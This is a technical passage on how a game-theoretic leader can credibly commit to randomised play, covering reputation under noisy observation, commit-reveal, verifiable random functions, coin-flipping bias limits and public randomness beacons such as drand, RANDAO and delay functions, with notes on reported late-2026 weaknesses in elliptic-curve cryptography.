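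A reputation of this kind may not last. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2002) proves that, under fairly mild conditions, followers who see the leader's actions only through noise eventually learn that an ordinary leader is ordinary, unless the behaviour it imitates could be an equilibrium without any reputation. Once the followers have nearly made up their minds, one more observation hardly changes their beliefs, so a single small lapse does little harm to the leader's reputation. The leader therefore lapses repeatedly, and the followers eventually learn from the accumulated lapses that it is ordinary. A reputation for mixing has a similar weakness even when followers see every action clearly, because each lapse looks like a normal result of randomising.

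Exactly even odds are an exception in this game because they leave each follower indifferent, and so willing to reward or punish the leader. If the signals are accurate and the leader is patient, followers can always play R after seeing D, and play R only about half the time after seeing U. By playing U, the leader then gains 1 now and loses about 1 on average in the next round, so it is willing to keep randomising evenly for ever. But the punishments reduce its payoff to about 2, the same as it would get by committing to D outright, so it loses the extra half point from a mixed commitment.

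Reputation also depends on an identity that others can recognise. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* describes anonymous agents that cheat a partner, then leave at once for a stranger who can't check their history. One defence is to start every relationship with some unrewarding rounds, so that switching partners lowers an agent's payoff. In one of the paper's examples, loyal partners eventually average 8 a round, while an agent that cheats in every second round and then finds a new partner averages 6. This defence relies on partners leaving when they see a breach, but when a leader overrides a private coin, its partner sees no definite sign of it.

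### Noisy and costly observation

Reputation works because the followers are unsure what kind of leader they face. Bagwell (1995) argued in *Commitment and observability in games* that without that uncertainty, even slightly unreliable observation can undermine a commitment. Suppose Conitzer's leader irrevocably chooses one action, and the follower receives a report of it that is wrong 1% of the time. In an equilibrium where the leader was certain to play D, the follower would dismiss any report of U as an error and always play R. But the leader would then do better by playing U, so no such equilibrium exists. The only equilibrium in pure strategies is therefore U against L, as if the leader had no power to commit. The same is true for any error rate above zero.

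The argument also applies when a follower infers the leader's odds from past play. A follower that is already certain of those odds will attribute any unusual sample to chance, so the leader loses nothing by changing the odds.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding mixed strategies. Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium that is close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, give formulas for this equilibrium in a game with the same structure as Conitzer's. If reports are wrong with probability ε, the leader plays D with probability 1 − ε. The follower always plays R after a report of D, and plays R with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε) after a report of U, which is about 49% when ε is 1%.

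In this equilibrium the leader plays U just often enough that a report of U is as likely to be true as false. This gives the follower a reason to act on the report, and the follower's response deters the leader from playing U more often. The leader's expected payoff is about 1.99, compared with 2 when observation is perfect. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that with more players, at least one subgame perfect outcome of the noise-free game also survives small noise, except for coincidental payoffs.

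The noisy game has equilibria both with and without the leader's advantage, so theory alone doesn't settle which one players will reach. Huck and Müller tested the game on students who played five rounds with changing partners. With 1% noise, the number of leaders choosing the equivalent of D rose from 13 out of 20 in the first round to 19 in the last. With 10% noise, it rose from 7 to 14. So commitment still largely worked among people who had time to learn. But Schlag (2001) analysed the game under many models of evolution and learning, and found that almost all of them allow play to settle where the leader has no advantage. Results from students may therefore be a poor guide to software agents that learn by other rules.

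Commitment can fail, just as it can with noise, if looking at the leader's action slightly lowers the follower's payoff. A follower that is sure the leader will play D has no reason to look, and a leader that nobody watches plays U. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that in many standard games, this small loss reduces equilibrium payoffs to those of a game in which the follower can't see the leader's action. Commitment regains its value if the players are only boundedly rational, as in models where they sometimes make mistakes but make them less often when they would lose more. For agents that calculate exactly, checking a commitment should be free or automatic.

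### When the follower sees only part of the action

In *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, the follower sees only which group the leader's action belongs to. The leader can build a reputation for how often it plays from each group, but within a group it will always choose the action that gives it the highest payoff. Conitzer illustrates this with the following game, in which the leader picks a row and its payoff is listed first.

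| | Follower plays A | Follower plays B |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| b | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| c | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| d | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

Without commitment, the leader plays a, the follower plays B, and the leader gets 2. With full commitment, the leader mixes a and b evenly, the follower plays A, and the leader gets 6.5. Now suppose the follower can't tell a from b, or c from d. A promise to play b isn't credible, because a looks the same to the follower and always gives the leader more. The leader's best credible plan is to mix a and d evenly, while the follower mixes A and B evenly. Against the follower's mix, c gives the leader no more than d, so the leader has no reason to switch from d to c, and it gets 3.5.

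How much a leader loses by leaving some of its actions indistinguishable to the follower depends on the game. Conitzer constructs games in which the leader gets almost the highest possible payoff if the follower can tell every action apart, but almost nothing if any two look alike. In other games, the leader gets nearly the whole benefit if the follower can tell any two groups of actions apart. A leader therefore needs to know which actions the follower most needs to distinguish before it puts effort into making any of them visible.

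He also considers a trusted mediator that draws a pair of actions and privately tells each player its own part. In one example, the leader can raise its average payoff from 2 to 2⅓ by selectively disobeying its instructions. It plays from the wrong group in some rounds and compensates in others. Counting can't expose this, because the frequencies are exactly right, even among rounds in which the follower received the same recommendation. But if the mediator publishes the leader's instruction after each round, anyone can compare it with the group the leader played from, and a single mismatch proves the breach.

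## Drawing in secret and proving it later

Cryptography can replace Conitzer's mediator, who publishes the leader's instruction after each round. The leader draws a number in private, acts on it, and proves afterwards that it could not have produced a different number.

### Sealing an action is not enough

The simplest tool is commit-reveal, in which a player publishes a sealed value, such as a hash, and opens it later. A buyer's agent that seals "check" or "do not check" this way has to add a long random string to the message before hashing it. Otherwise, the supplier could hash both messages and see which one the buyer had sealed.

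In *Computational Extensive-Form Games*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) treat such a scheme as the computational version of a sealed envelope. In their example, player 1 seals one of two alternatives, player 2 picks one openly, and player 1 then either opens the envelope or destroys it. Player 1 wins if it opens the envelope and the choices differ, and loses otherwise. They prove that every Nash equilibrium of the game with real envelopes has a counterpart in the cryptographic version, as long as the players have limited computing power and ignore negligible gains.

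Sealing works in that game because player 1 has its own reasons to choose at random, as in matching pennies. The leader in Conitzer's game has no such reasons. It can seal U in every round, open every envelope honestly, and claim that its coin came up U each time. Commit-reveal proves that the leader fixed its action before the follower moved, but does not show the follower the odds behind the choice.

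### Tossing a coin into a well

The follower can close this gap by supplying part of the randomness. In 1981 Manuel Blum presented a way for two people who don't trust each other to toss a coin by telephone. Brandão (2015), in *Very-efficient simulatable flipping of many coins into a well*, sets out the method in four steps, here with the leader going first:

1. The leader picks a bit *a*, either 0 or 1, and sends the follower a sealed copy.
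2. The follower picks a bit *b* and sends it openly.
3. The leader opens *a*.
4. Both compute the coin, which is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ.

The coin is fair if at least one side picks its bit fairly. For example, a leader that always seals 0 gains nothing, because the coin then equals *b*, which the follower chose at random. For uneven odds, the two sides can combine long strings of bits and read the result as a number between 0 and 1.

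Opening *a* immediately would reveal the draw to the follower before it moves, so the leader should wait until both have acted. Until then, the leader knows both bits and therefore the coin, while the follower has only *b* and a sealed copy of *a*. Cryptographers compare this to tossing a coin into a well, where the leader can see how the coin landed but cannot change it, and the follower cannot see it until the leader allows it. Brandão also describes a 2003 variant by Yehuda Lindell, in which one party receives a random string and the other receives only the result of applying an agreed function to it. If the function is a hash, the follower receives a digest and can later check the revealed draw against it.

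Agents that frequently interact need a new sealed value for every draw. Wang, Li and colleagues reduce this work with a hash chain in *Verifying Loot-box Probability Without Source-code Disclosure*. Applied here, the leader would hash a secret number, hash the result, and repeat this for, say, 1,000 steps, publishing only the final digest. It would then use the earlier values in reverse order, one per round, starting with the one just before that digest. The follower can check each value by hashing it once and comparing the result with the last value the leader revealed. Nobody can compute the chain backwards, so unused values stay secret, even though the published digest bound the leader to all of them from the start.

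### Verifiable random functions

Blum's method needs a message from the follower for every draw, which is awkward for a leader with hundreds of followers who each want to be sure of the result. A verifiable random function, or VRF, avoids this problem. Silvio Micali, Michael Rabin and Salil Vadhan introduced VRFs in 1999. A VRF is a hash function with a secret key. Only the holder of the key can compute the output for a given input, but the holder can attach a proof that anyone can check with the matching public key.

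Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues, in *Verifiable Random Functions (VRFs)*, give detailed specifications. Engineers know the document as RFC 9381. It has informational status and is not a formal internet standard. Two of the properties it defines are essential for a mixed commitment:

- Uniqueness means that the key holder cannot prove two different outputs for the same input, so the leader cannot choose its draw.
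- Pseudorandomness means that the output looks random to anyone who has neither the secret key nor the proof, even if they have seen outputs and proofs for other inputs. The follower therefore cannot work out the draw early.

In many ordinary digital signature schemes, the signer can produce many valid signatures on the same message. A leader that derived its draw from such a signature could keep signing until it got a draw it liked.

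The most common kind of VRF uses an elliptic curve, which for this purpose is a finite set of points with a rule for adding them. Multiplying a point *B* by a whole number *x* means adding *B* to itself *x* times. Computers can do this quickly even when *x* is enormous, but recovering *x* from *B* and *xB*, which is called the discrete logarithm problem, is believed to be impractical. The leader's secret key is *x*, and its public key is *Y* = *xB*, where *B* is a point that everyone uses.

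To compute an output, the leader hashes the input to a point *H*, multiplies *H* by *x* to get Γ = *xH*, and hashes Γ. To prove that it used the same *x* as in its public key without revealing *x*, it picks a secret random number *k*, computes *c* by hashing *Y*, *H*, Γ, *kB* and *kH* together, and sets *s* = *k* + *cx*. The proof consists of Γ, *c* and *s*. The follower computes *sB* − *cY* and *sH* − *c*Γ. If the leader followed the rules, these equal *kB* and *kH*, so hashing them with *Y*, *H* and Γ gives *c* again.

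To get a different output, the leader would have to use a Γ other than *xH*. Whatever points it then substituted for *kB* and *kH*, only one value of *c* would pass the follower's test, and the leader cannot choose *c* because it comes from the hash. With the usual 128-bit *c*, each attempt has about a 1 in 2^128 chance of succeeding.

### A complete protocol for even odds

With these pieces, the leader in Conitzer's game can bind itself to U and D at 50:50.

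1. The leader publishes its rule: play D if the draw is below 0.5, and U otherwise. If it left this open, it could decide after drawing which half stood for which action.
2. It registers one VRF public key in a public log that records the time. It can't claim later to have been using another key. The follower also runs the validity check that RFC 9381 offers for public keys, which rules out keys built to give predictable outputs.
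3. At a time agreed in advance, after the registration, a randomness beacon publishes a random value *R*. (A beacon is a public service that issues fresh random numbers on a schedule.) The VRF input consists of the name of the game, the round number and *R*. The leader didn't know *R* when it chose its key, so it couldn't search for a lucky key, and it has no freedom to vary the input.
4. The leader computes the output, reads it as a whole number and divides by 2^256, the number of possible outputs, to get a draw between 0 and 1. If the output begins with the hexadecimal digits 9c, for example, the draw is about 0.61 and the leader must play U. The follower cannot compute the draw, so it still faces even odds.
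5. Both players act.
6. The leader publishes the proof. The follower verifies it, repeats the division, and compares the instruction with what the leader did. A leader that drew 0.31 and played U cannot produce a proof that hides the breach. If it publishes nothing, the follower counts that as a breach too, since the leader could otherwise stay silent whenever it had disobeyed.

The leader can use the same key in later rounds with a new *R* each time, and any number of followers can check the same proof. But the proof covers only the instruction, so followers need another way to see what the leader did.

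Being able to prove its draw can also hurt the leader. Suppose the follower threatens to play L unless the leader proves, before the follower moves, that it drew D. If the leader gives in, its average payoff falls from 2.5 to 1.5, the same as if it had tossed its coin in public. The follower can avoid this problem by sealing its own move before *R* appears. The draw then no longer needs to be secret, and the players could use *R* itself as the draw. Likewise, a buyer doesn't need a secret draw if its supplier has already shipped. The VRF is useful when the leader has to know its action before the follower has finished moving, as when an inspector has to book a journey.

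### Grinding and restarts

Steps 2 and 3 exist to prevent grinding, which means trying many keys, seeds or inputs and keeping the one with the most convenient result. If the leader knew *R* before choosing its key, it could generate five keys, compute the draw for each, and register one that gives U. The chance that all five give D is (1/2)^5, so the leader would get U about 97% of the time. A follower that still believed the odds were even would play R and average 0.03 instead of 0.5. An ordinary computer can generate thousands of keys in a second, so the leader could try far more than five.

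Using one key for many rounds limits how much the leader can bias the draws, but doesn't eliminate the bias. If the leader knew the inputs for 100 future rounds and tried 1,000 keys, the key that gave U most often would typically do so in about 66 of those rounds.

A late *R* gives no protection if the leader can register five keys in advance and decide afterwards which one counts. Blockchains that choose participants by lottery have a similar problem. *Practical Large-Scale Proof-of-Stake Asynchronous Total-Order Broadcast* (Alpos, Cachin and colleagues) describes how a participant could open several accounts and move all its money to the luckiest one. To prevent this, the lottery uses an unpredictable seed and counts the money each account held before anyone could predict that seed. The equivalent for a mixed commitment is to allow each leader only one key, registered before *R*.

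Restarts have the same effect as extra keys. In Blum's protocol, the leader learns the result of the toss first. If it dislikes the result, it can pretend that the connection failed and ask to start again. A leader that wants U and is allowed one restart without penalty gets U on the first toss half the time and on the second toss in half of the remaining cases, for a total of 75%.

A follower that knows how many tries the leader has can compensate by insisting on a lower stated chance of U. With *k* tries, a stated chance *u* becomes a real chance of 1 − (1 − *u*)^*k*.

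| Tries | Real chance of U if the rule states 50% | Stated chance that keeps the real chance at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 29.3% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 12.9% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 6.7% |

No adjustment works if the number of tries is unlimited, so the protocol has to fix the key before *R*. Restarts are easier to deal with because a VRF always gives the same output for the same input. The players only need to agree that an interrupted round resumes with the same *R*.

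### Cleve's limit

Suppose the follower must settle on a result even if the leader stops responding. In Blum's protocol, the follower would then toss its own coin, and a leader that stopped whenever it disliked the result would again get the one it wanted 75% of the time. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that longer protocols can reduce this advantage but never remove it. In any two-party protocol with *m* rounds, one side can bias the other's coin by an amount on the order of 1/*m* by choosing when to stop.

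To see why, suppose each party always has a backup coin, the result it would settle on if the other stopped at that point. The two backup coins are independent before any messages and always agree by the end, so the chance that they agree rises from 50% to 100% over roughly 2*m* messages. At least one message must therefore raise it by about 1/(4*m*). The party that sends this message can look at its own backup coin before deciding whether to send it, which gives it some choice over whether the other side's old or new backup coin takes effect.

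Cleve's limit holds however strong the encryption is. In 2009 Tal Moran, Moni Naor and Gil Segev constructed a protocol whose bias over *m* rounds is of the order of 1/*m*, so the limit is close to the best possible. Reducing the bias to around 1% would take roughly a hundred rounds of messages for each coin.

The limit applies to two parties who have no outside help and must end up with a coin flip whatever happens. The VRF protocol avoids it by taking *R* from a beacon and treating a missing proof as a breach. Treating a missing proof as a breach works only if the leader loses something by it, such as a deposit.

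### Proving a draw when the odds stay secret

Sometimes the leader wants to prove that it randomises within certain limits without publishing the exact odds. Video game companies have a similar problem with loot boxes, which are purchases that yield a random item. Apple's and Google's app stores require companies to disclose the odds, but players have no practical way to check them, and companies regard their algorithms as trade secrets.

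Wang and colleagues address this with a functional commitment, which seals a whole function instead of a single value. The company can later prove that the sealed function gives a particular output for a particular input, while keeping the rest of the function hidden. Their check of the odds works as follows:

1. The company publishes a commitment to its function, the chance of winning that it claims, and a public rule for turning random numbers into test cases.
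2. After a set delay, a beacon publishes a random value, and the rule turns that value into test cases.
3. The company runs its function on the test cases and proves that the results come from the sealed function.
4. Anyone can verify the proofs and test statistically whether the function wins as often as the company claims.

The delay prevents the company from designing a function that behaves well only on the test cases, and the commitment keeps it from switching to a worse function after passing. The commitment also protects the company from rivals who might publish fake results, because only the company can produce valid proofs.

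The test's main advantage for a mixed commitment is that it can take place before the first round of play. A follower that counts a leader's actions may need years to detect a small departure from the promised odds, whereas a leader with a sealed function could supply thousands of test results in one batch. Those results would still be statistical evidence of the odds rather than exact proof.

When a player opens a real loot box, the company and the player each contribute to the random input, much as in Blum's protocol, and the company proves that it used the sealed function. The function can take other inputs, such as the number of boxes the player has already opened, but the company has to declare them, so it can't secretly give some players worse odds. Wang and colleagues assume that the company never breaks off, even though it learns the outcome first. That assumption excludes the free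 restart, so a leader adapting their design would still need a penalty for breaking off.

The leader would also have to avoid revealing its draws. Suppose its secret rule is to check deliveries when the draw is below 0.3. If it reveals that it checked after drawing 0.28 and did not check after drawing 0.33, the supplier learns that the probability of a check is between 28% and 33%. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the sealed function gives "check" for the hidden draw without disclosing the draw.

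### Secret random numbers on a blockchain

A leader can also obtain its draw from a group instead of computing it with its own key. Fatemi and Goharshady published a method for doing this on a blockchain in 2023, and *Smart Contracts for Trustless Sampling of Correlated Equilibria*, by Barakbayeva, Cai and colleagues, describes and uses it. Several participants contribute to a single random number that only one of them can see. That participant can later reveal the number and prove that it came from the protocol unaltered. *SRNG* (Barakbayeva, Cai and Goharshady, 2024) presents a more efficient version.

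In a simplified scheme, each contributor picks a number and records its digest on the blockchain. Once all the digests are recorded, the contributors send the leader their encrypted numbers, and the leader adds them up, dropping any digits beyond a fixed length. If at least one contributor chose at random and told only the leader, the sum is random and the follower cannot know it. To prove its draw later, the leader reveals the numbers, and anyone can check them against the digests.

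All contributors must send digests of their numbers before anyone reveals a number. Otherwise, the leader could tell an accomplice who sends last which number would produce the sum it wanted. Even with digests first, an accomplice could withhold its number when the leader disliked the sum, which would amount to restarting the draw. A working protocol has to recover missing numbers or penalize withholding. Unlike a VRF, the group method doesn't leave the draw to the leader, but it needs several contributors who don't all collude.

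### Why computed numbers are random enough

A 256-bit key and the public inputs determine every draw the leader will ever make, so a VRF doesn't create new randomness. This matters against an opponent with unlimited computing power. *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2018) shows that perfect play over *n* rounds of matching pennies uses *n* random bits. If a player has only (1 − γ)*n* bits, such an opponent can win at least γ per round on average.

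The opponent lists every sequence of moves that the player's random bits could produce. In each round it predicts the move that most of the remaining sequences contain, then crosses out the sequences that don't match the player's actual move. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half the list, so the opponent soon knows which sequence the player is using. Over 1,000 rounds against a player with 256 random bits, the opponent wins an average of at least 0.744 pennies per round.

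Real opponents cannot go through a list of 2^256 sequences. Budinich and Fortnow therefore also consider players whose computing time grows only polynomially with *n*. In their model, such players can reach an approximate equilibrium with far fewer than *n* random bits if and only if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but impractical to reverse. In an approximate equilibrium, neither player can gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy. Their model also lets each player simulate the other's strategy, so an agent whose code is public can still be unpredictable if its key is secret.

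### The assumptions after the findings of late 2026

The existence of one-way functions is an unproven assumption. Proving it would also prove that P differs from NP, which would settle the best-known open question in computer science. The practical tools rest on more specific assumptions, and they fail in different ways if those are false.

| Tool | Problem that has to be hard | What happens if it is easy |
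|---|---|---|
| Hash commitments and hash chains | Reversing the hash, or finding two inputs with one digest | The follower can read sealed values, or the leader can change them |
| Elliptic-curve VRF | Discrete logarithms on the curve | The follower can compute draws early |
| RSA VRF | Reversing the RSA function, for instance by factoring a large number | The follower can compute draws early |
| Functional commitments that use pairings | Discrete logarithms on special curves | The leader can forge proofs about its hidden odds |

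The security of elliptic curves is now in doubt. On 2 December 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but the agencies said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods. They added that the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, and are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography.

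The best public clue is a list of methods the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators to look for in their systems. It includes pairing-based cryptography, EdDSA signatures, and all elliptic curves except two large ones, P-384 and P-521. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that the 256-bit curves P-256 and Curve25519 are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384 and large RSA keys.

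Other evidence favours Valsorda's reading. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) reports hearing from a reliable source that P-256 is broken, in the cryptographer's sense of being weaker than it should be. According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027.

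This matters for VRFs because every elliptic-curve VRF defined in RFC 9381 uses P-256 or a form of Curve25519. int08h (2026), in *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*, says that no public paper answers whether VRFs and pairings are affected. vitalik.eth (2026), in *What AI math is like*, mentions a rumoured attack whose running time grows with the cube root of the size of the curve, whereas that of the best established attacks grows with the square root. On a 256-bit curve, the rumoured attack would cut the work from about 2^128 steps to about 2^85, which is an enormous amount of computation but conceivable. On P-384 it would still take about 2^128 steps.

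An attack of this kind would expose the leader's secret key and let the follower compute each draw before moving, which would again cut the leader's average to 1.5. The leader still could not fake a draw, because its public key belongs to only one *x* and a false Γ would almost never pass the test even if *x* were easy to find. A leader could reduce the risk of exposure by registering a new key shortly before each game, unless attackers can do most of the work in advance for all keys on the same curve.

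Hidden-odds proofs are more vulnerable. One option in the implementation by Wang and colleagues is a 2010 scheme based on pairings. A leader that could compute discrete logarithms on the scheme's curve could prove false results for its sealed function, leaving the follower unprotected.

Replacing the VRF is difficult. RSA is absent from the NSA's list, but the RSA version in RFC 9381 guarantees uniqueness only for honestly generated keys. Goldberg and colleagues forbid its use where an adversary might choose the key, and the follower faces that risk when the leader generates its own key. The leader would have to prove that its key is well formed or let a trusted party generate it. The elliptic-curve method should also work on P-384, although RFC 9381 defines no such version. Valsorda regards both RSA and P-384 as stopgaps. The NIST post-quantum standards cover key exchange and signatures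 but include no VRF, and their main signature scheme lets a signer produce many signatures on one message.

For many agents, the hash chain is the easiest replacement. In step 2 the leader publishes the end of a chain instead of a VRF key. In step 4 it hashes the next secret value together with *R* to get its draw, and in step 6 it reveals that secret value. The chain is less convenient because it has a fixed length and the leader must use its values in order, but the draw no longer depends on elliptic curves or RSA.

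The NSA's list includes no hash functions, but this is only weakly reassuring because the list deals with key exchange, signatures and certificates. AI has also disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. This doesn't settle whether one-way functions exist, and vitalik.eth notes that most of the recent algorithmic discoveries are far too slow to matter at practical sizes.

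## Public randomness beacons and who can bias them

The protocol for even odds needs a value *R* that the leader cannot know when it registers its key and cannot influence afterwards. In 1983 Michael Rabin proposed taking such values from a public beacon. Two parties who need a fair draw can agree in advance to use, say, the first number the beacon issues after noon.

Cai and Goharshady (2023), in *Game-theoretic Randomness for Proof-of-Stake*, list four properties that a beacon should have:

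- Nobody can bias it, so every value stays equally likely.
- Nobody can learn anything about a value before the beacon publishes it.
- It always produces a value.
- Anyone can verify that the value came from the proper process.

*Randomness beacons in theory and practice* (Bonneau, 2025) adds that everyone must agree on the value. If there were two, the leader could use whichever suited it. The third property also protects the first, because someone who can block values can bias the result by blocking the ones they dislike.

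### A single operator

In the simplest beacon, one trusted organisation generates random numbers, signs them and publishes them with the time. NIST runs such a service. According to NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, the cryptographer Ron Rivest helped motivate the project by pointing out that public randomness could be valuable for auditing voting machines.

A signature proves that NIST issued a number, but not that the number was random. A single dishonest operator or intruder could choose the value or leak it early. In *Probabilistic Smart Contracts*, Chatterjee, Goharshady and Pourdamghani (2019) make the same objection to services that supply blockchains with outside random numbers. Two agents negotiating a delivery may reasonably trust NIST to have no interest in the result, but they cannot check whether someone chose or leaked the number.

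### A group that shares one key

The drand network, which started in 2019, divides the operator's power among many computers, called nodes:

1. During setup, the nodes jointly create a signing key. Each node holds only a share of it.
2. In each round, every node uses its share to produce a partial signature on the round number. Some versions include the previous signature in the message too.
3. Any 11 partial signatures combine into a full one. Each message has only one valid signature, so the result is the same whichever 11 nodes take part.
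4. Anyone can check the signature against the group's public key. The random value is the hash of the signature, according to drand's documentation.

Bonneau's figures are for 20 nodes and a value every 30 seconds. A newer network that drand (2023) launched publishes every three seconds.

After setup, the key and the round number completely determine the value, so no group of nodes can change it. But 11 colluding nodes could compute it early. On the newer network they could do so for any future round, and nobody would notice, since the published values would still be correct. Ten nodes could halt the beacon by refusing to sign. Either attack might need fewer conspirators than nodes, because drand lists 15 independent organisations as members, and if those 15 run all 20 nodes, some run more than one.

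The recent findings about elliptic curves create another risk. drand's signatures rely on pairings, which are on the NSA's list of methods to look for. An attacker who could compute discrete logarithms on drand's curve could work out the group's private key from its public key and predict every round without any node's help, but still could not change a value.

### Contributions revealed in turn

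The Ethereum blockchain builds its random numbers from contributions by many participants. It divides time into 12-second slots, with 32 slots to an epoch. For each slot, it selects a validator, an account that has locked up money as a stake, to propose a block of transactions. The proposer also signs the epoch number, and the protocol mixes the hash of that signature into a running value called the RANDAO. eth2book's *Part 2* compares this to passing a deck of cards around a table for each person to shuffle.

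A proposer cannot choose its signature, but it can withhold its block, which loses it the block's reward and leaves the running value unchanged. The last proposer before a draw can therefore compute both possible results and pick one. A validator with the last *k* slots has 2^*k* options.

On an even draw, controlling the last slot therefore raises the chance of a preferred result from 50% to 75%, and controlling the last two raises it to about 94%. Alpturer and Weinberg (2024), in *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum*, give the probability that someone with a share α of all stake controls exactly the last *k* slots as (1 − α)α^*k*. If everyone else publishes their blocks, that person gets the result they want with probability

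Σ (1 − α)α^*k* [1 − (1/2)^(2^*k*)], summing over *k* = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

The last column of the table applies this formula. The middle columns give the share of blocks that a manipulator could win. Most research measures this share because the RANDAO selects future proposers. Alpturer and Weinberg calculated it for withholding alone. In *Forking the RANDAO*, Nagy, Tapolcai and colleagues considered a manipulator who can also push other people's blocks off the chain by secretly building a rival branch.

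| Share of stake | Share of blocks, withholding | Share of blocks, withholding and forking | Chance of winning an even draw, withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.05% | 5.05% | 51.3% |
| 10% | 10.19% | 10.19% | 52.7% |
| 20% | 20.68% | 20.96% | 55.8% |
| 30% | 31.45% | 32.84% | 59.3% |

The gains in blocks are small because a manipulator has to give up some blocks to win others. Someone who wants to win one valuable draw may accept losing a block or two, so the last column is the better guide for a mixed commitment. A manipulator with about 18% of the stake can raise a 50% chance to 55%.

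The gain from manipulation also depends on what blocks are worth. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) models a case in which five consecutive blocks earn a large bonus, as they might for someone manipulating a market price. In that case, a manipulator with 30% of the stake raises their income by about 10%, compared with 5% when every block pays the same.

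A manipulator who plans ahead can do far better. *Slot a la carte* (Tapolcai, Ladóczki and Nagy, 2025) studies an attacker who spends several epochs manoeuvring into a strong position before a particular slot. *RANDAO target slot attack analysis*, a post about that work, puts the chance of winning the chosen slot at 65% with 28% of the stake and 99.5% with 33%. The attacker with 28% can choose among 24 outcomes on average. A 50/50 draw is much easier to win than a slot, because with just eight outcomes to choose from, all eight would be unfavourable only once in 256 times.

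Nagy and colleagues searched Ethereum's history from September 2022 to October 2024 and found no statistically significant sign of manipulation. The largest staking group, Lido, published all its final blocks on 12,883 occasions when it would have gained by withholding at least one. That is some evidence of restraint, but the tests were designed to detect systematic attempts to win blocks. Someone manipulating a single draw to influence an outside game could do so by missing one block, which looks like a network fault. The withheld signature stays secret, so nobody else can compute what the draw would have been.

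Alpturer and colleagues show that one remedy, fines concentrated on the last slots of an epoch, can make honest behaviour close to optimal for someone seeking block rewards. An outside game is harder to protect. The last proposer knows which value will result if it reveals and which if it withholds, so it withholds only when that helps, and a fine deters it only if the fine exceeds its whole gain. Ethereum cannot measure how much money depends on a given value elsewhere.

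*Unpredictable RANDAO* proposes threshold signatures that would cut the options of a manipulator who controls *k* slots from 2^*k* to *k* + 1, which still leaves two options with one slot. A separate plan from Ethereum Improvement Proposals would replace the signatures with hash chains to resist quantum computers, but proposers could still withhold their contributions. Abrams (2026) reports in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* that the Ethereum Foundation said on 6 December 2026 that the blockchain was safe from attacks with today's computers, but that a system used by privacy apps such as Tornado Cash was not.

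### Delay functions

The last contributor has an advantage only if it can compute the result in time to act on it. A verifiable delay function takes a fixed number of steps that a computer must perform one after another, so adding more computers doesn't speed it up. Checking the answer is quick. Repeated squaring is an example, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. A beacon can use such a function as follows:

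1. Until a deadline, anyone may publish a contribution. Nobody needs to seal theirs first.
2. A hash combines all the contributions into one starting value.
3. Anyone runs the delay function on that value and publishes the answer with a proof.

Suppose contributions are open for one minute and the fastest known machine needs an hour for step 3. A cheater would need a machine more than 60 times as fast to test even one contribution before the deadline. The beacon is therefore secure if at least one contributor picks a number at random and keeps it secret until publishing it, even if all the others collude.

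A delay function gets around Cleve's limit, under which some party can always bias a coin flip by stopping at the right moment. Bonneau reports a 2025 proof that any beacon able to withstand a dishonest majority needs some kind of delay function. The Chia blockchain has used one since 2021.

*Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons* (2026) describes two remaining risks. Someone with faster hardware may learn the random value before everyone else, even if they are too late to change it. If only one party computes the value, it can also discard results it dislikes and force another run, so step 3 should be open to anyone.

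The design also depends on at least one contributor choosing its number at random. A contributor that always sends 0 obeys the rules but adds no randomness. Cai and Goharshady propose paying contributors through a game whose only equilibrium is for everyone to choose uniformly at random. As in matching pennies, the players randomise out of self-interest.

### Randomness from a Bell test

A beacon can also draw its numbers from a physical process that nobody could have predicted. The University of Colorado's beacon, CURBy, uses a Bell test, in which two separated stations measure pairs of entangled particles with randomly chosen settings. Quantum theory predicts stronger correlations between their results than any plan fixed in advance could produce. If the stations observe such correlations and could not signal to each other during the measurements, the results cannot all have been predetermined,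 even if the equipment came from an untrustworthy supplier. *Certified Randomness with Optimal Rate* (2026) notes that the security of this kind of beacon depends on the stations being unable to communicate. They are placed so far apart that light cannot travel between them in time.

The raw results are unpredictable but not uniform, so a program called an extractor condenses them into uniform bits. The extractor also needs a random seed. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes how CURBy commits to its inputs before a drand value supplies the seed. An operator that faked its measurements therefore could not tailor them to the seed without help from at least 11 drand nodes. It could still claim that a run had failed when it disliked the result. If the players then switched to another beacon, the operator would get a second draw, so the players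 should agree in advance on what happens if a value never appears.

### What a commitment is worth when the leader can bias the draw

Suppose the leader in Conitzer's game promises to play U and D with equal probability, but can bias the beacon so that U comes up 55% of the time. If the follower doesn't know this, it keeps playing R, so its average payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.45 while the leader's rises from 2.5 to 2.55. If the follower knows about the bias, it expects 0.55 from L and 0.45 from R, so it plays L and the leader's average payoff falls to 0.55.

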